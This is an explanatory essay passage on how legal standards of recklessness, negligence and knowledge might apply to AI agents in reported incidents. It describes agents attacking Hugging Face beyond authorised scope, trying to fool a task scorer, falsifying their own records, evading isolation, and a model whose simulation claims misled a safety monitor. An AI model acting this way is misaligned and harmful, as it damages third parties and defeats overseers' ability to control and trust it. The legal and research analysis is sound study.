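Some of Anthropic's experiments suggest that the model was reckless. Investigators reran it from just before it committed to the plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the signs. When they inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, it never continued by the original route. The model was apparently willing to risk harming somebody, but not to go ahead when harm was certain. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its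 operators would not see the answer, compared with 13% otherwise.

Readings of the model's internal activity are weak evidence for the same conclusion. The model referred to a simulation when taking 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these, a tool that translates internal activity into words described the surroundings as real. Anthropic does not treat this as decisive, because the tool can invent details.

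Wilful blindness is the hardest interpretation to support. The model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, but it may have had no reason to. The *Model Penal Code* requires awareness of a high probability, and 5% is far below that.

Negligence would fit a model that simply continued what it was already doing. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Training may also have contributed. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards concluding that they are in one. A mock website has no outsiders to hurt, so a model that ignored outsiders while training on one would have lost no reward.

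To decide between recklessness and negligence, investigators would need to know what the network represented at around action 1,400. To show recklessness, they would need to detect, with several tools, a representation of the repository as possibly real, and find that weakening it changed something, such as the model's private answers. To test for wilful blindness, they could offer the model an easy, conclusive check of whether the internet was real, along with equally easy checks of matters irrelevant to whether it should stop. If the model used the other checks and avoided only that one, it would appear wilfully blind.

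### What OpenAI's agents noticed

OpenAI's agents left much clearer evidence that they knew they were going too far. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes its investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a colleague spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

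Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. Nearly all of those that joined the attack at its busiest seemed to hope that Hugging Face held information about the scorer. METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

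In *R v G* terms, these agents were aware that the target was real and that they had no permission. That awareness does not show that they foresaw damage, just as knowing he was stealing did not show that the gas-meter thief in *Cunningham* foresaw harm. Most of the reasoning that METR quotes is about rules and scorers, and little of it is about what might happen to Hugging Face or its users.

At least one agent was an exception. It realised that it could restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using, reasoned that doing so would pose huge ethical risks, and held back, though it continued with other parts of the attack. It had identified a harmful result of an action it had not taken, and the harm was unrelated to its score. This is close to what the law means by foresight of a side effect. Another agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Only three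 to six agents considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

The agents also mistakenly expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify any answer obtained by cheating, so they put great effort into falsifying those records. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up any such check. Investigators who knew only how the scorer worked could not have explained this effort, because it depended on what the agents expected.

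### Incident records and controlled experiments

A record of a real incident has an advantage over any experiment because the victims were real. When Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In every harmful run, the model had concluded, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. Researchers can't ethically let a model attack real strangers, so they cannot fully reproduce the mistake of treating a real situation as fake.

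The records have serious weaknesses. Investigators found the incidents by looking for harm, so the four cases are poor evidence of how often models notice that a system is real and leave it alone. The incidents also involved different models and tasks. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July warning that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

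Rerunning a record with one detail changed is a useful compromise because it can show whether that detail affects a model's choices. However, a court has to judge a single event, and reruns only measure a tendency. The research model stopped when it recognised a real company, so it isn't guilty of carrying on, even though it usually would have. Similarly, Mythos 5 admitted the danger and continued in some reruns, but that doesn't prove it was aware of the danger in the original run.

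Even this compromise was unavailable for about 95% of OpenAI's agents. METR could not query the research model behind them because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. METR also had to delegate much of its reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. It based its finding that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended on only 10 to 30 records. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, although those METR found were obvious small-scale tests.

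Written reasoning can also mislead its readers, and it could mislead a jury as it did one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's repeated references to a simulation led the monitor to misclassify actions as harmless. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

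### Judging the people behind the machine

Courts might avoid these difficulties by not asking what the machine foresaw. Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue for this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). In their view, current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, so if liability depended on intention, a company might escape it by using a program instead of an employee. They would hold AI programs to objective standards, which in practice would apply to the people who design, deploy and use them. Courts could require reasonable care, impose liability without fault, or treat a program as intending the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions.

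Treating a program this way would bring back for machines something like the rule in *DPP v Smith*, which Parliament abolished for people in 1967. The usual objection to such rules is weaker here. In *R v G*, the Law Lords recognised that it is unfair to convict a child of a serious crime for missing a danger he could not see. Making a company pay for harm from dangers its model missed is not comparably unfair, particularly if the company could have tested for them.

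Ayres and Balkin apply the same reasoning to defamation. An American public figure who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The rule is meant to keep fear of lawsuits from silencing people. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program cannot be frightened into silence, so a court should treat its false statements more like injuries from a badly designed product. A critic could answer that the program's developer can be frightened, and might make the program refuse to discuss public figures at all.

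California's lawsuit against OpenAI takes a similar approach. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI tested its models in a flawed way and without proper oversight, Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines". The suit also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

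The suit alleges both that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. The first claim depends on what a reasonable company would have anticipated, and the second on what people at OpenAI were aware of. According to METR's chronology, which is relevant to both, agents had already gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system on June 26. OpenAI began a security investigation on July 5, made changes, and approved new experiments on July 7. A court could consider what OpenAI should have learned from this without deciding whether any agent had beliefs. It would still have to decide how specific the company's foresight had to be, since OpenAI might have expected agents to break out again without expecting them to attack Hugging Face.

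Members of Congress have proposed going further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. "Unintended" presumably refers to people's intentions, so a victim would not have to prove anything about the model's state of mind. If the rule also imposes liability without fault, the developer's foresight would not matter either. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

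### Wrongs defined by a state of mind

Objective standards work well for compensating victims, but many wrongs are defined partly by what somebody knew or intended. Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, accessing a computer without authorisation is a crime only if the person knows at the time that they lack authorisation. Suppose the attack on Hugging Face had come under this law. Some agents seem to have known that they had no permission, but they are not legal persons. The people at OpenAI are legal persons, but the broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. If nobody at OpenAI knew about the access while it was happening, nobody committed this offence, even though a human employee who did the same thing with the same knowledge as the agents would have.

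Legislators could fill the gap with a new offence of failing to contain an AI system. That offence would punish carelessness, which is a different and usually lesser wrong than knowingly breaking in. The same problem arises with fraud, which requires dishonesty, and with murder, which requires an intention to kill or seriously injure. If a robot kills somebody whose death it predicted as virtually certain, a court applying an objective standard could order its owner to pay damages or convict a grossly careless engineer of manslaughter. It could not convict anyone of murder unless the law also treated the robot's prediction as some person's intention.

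Supporters of objective standards can reply that this result is correct. The label of murderer expresses the blame a person deserves for choosing to kill, and if no person made that choice, nobody deserves the label. This seems right about punishment, but there is still a practical reason to ask what the machine expected. A notice that access was prohibited stopped most of Opus 4.7's attacks, while Mythos 5 often carried on after stating that its target might be real. A court could order the same damages in both cases, but better information about permission would have prevented much of the harm in the first case and perhaps very little in the second.
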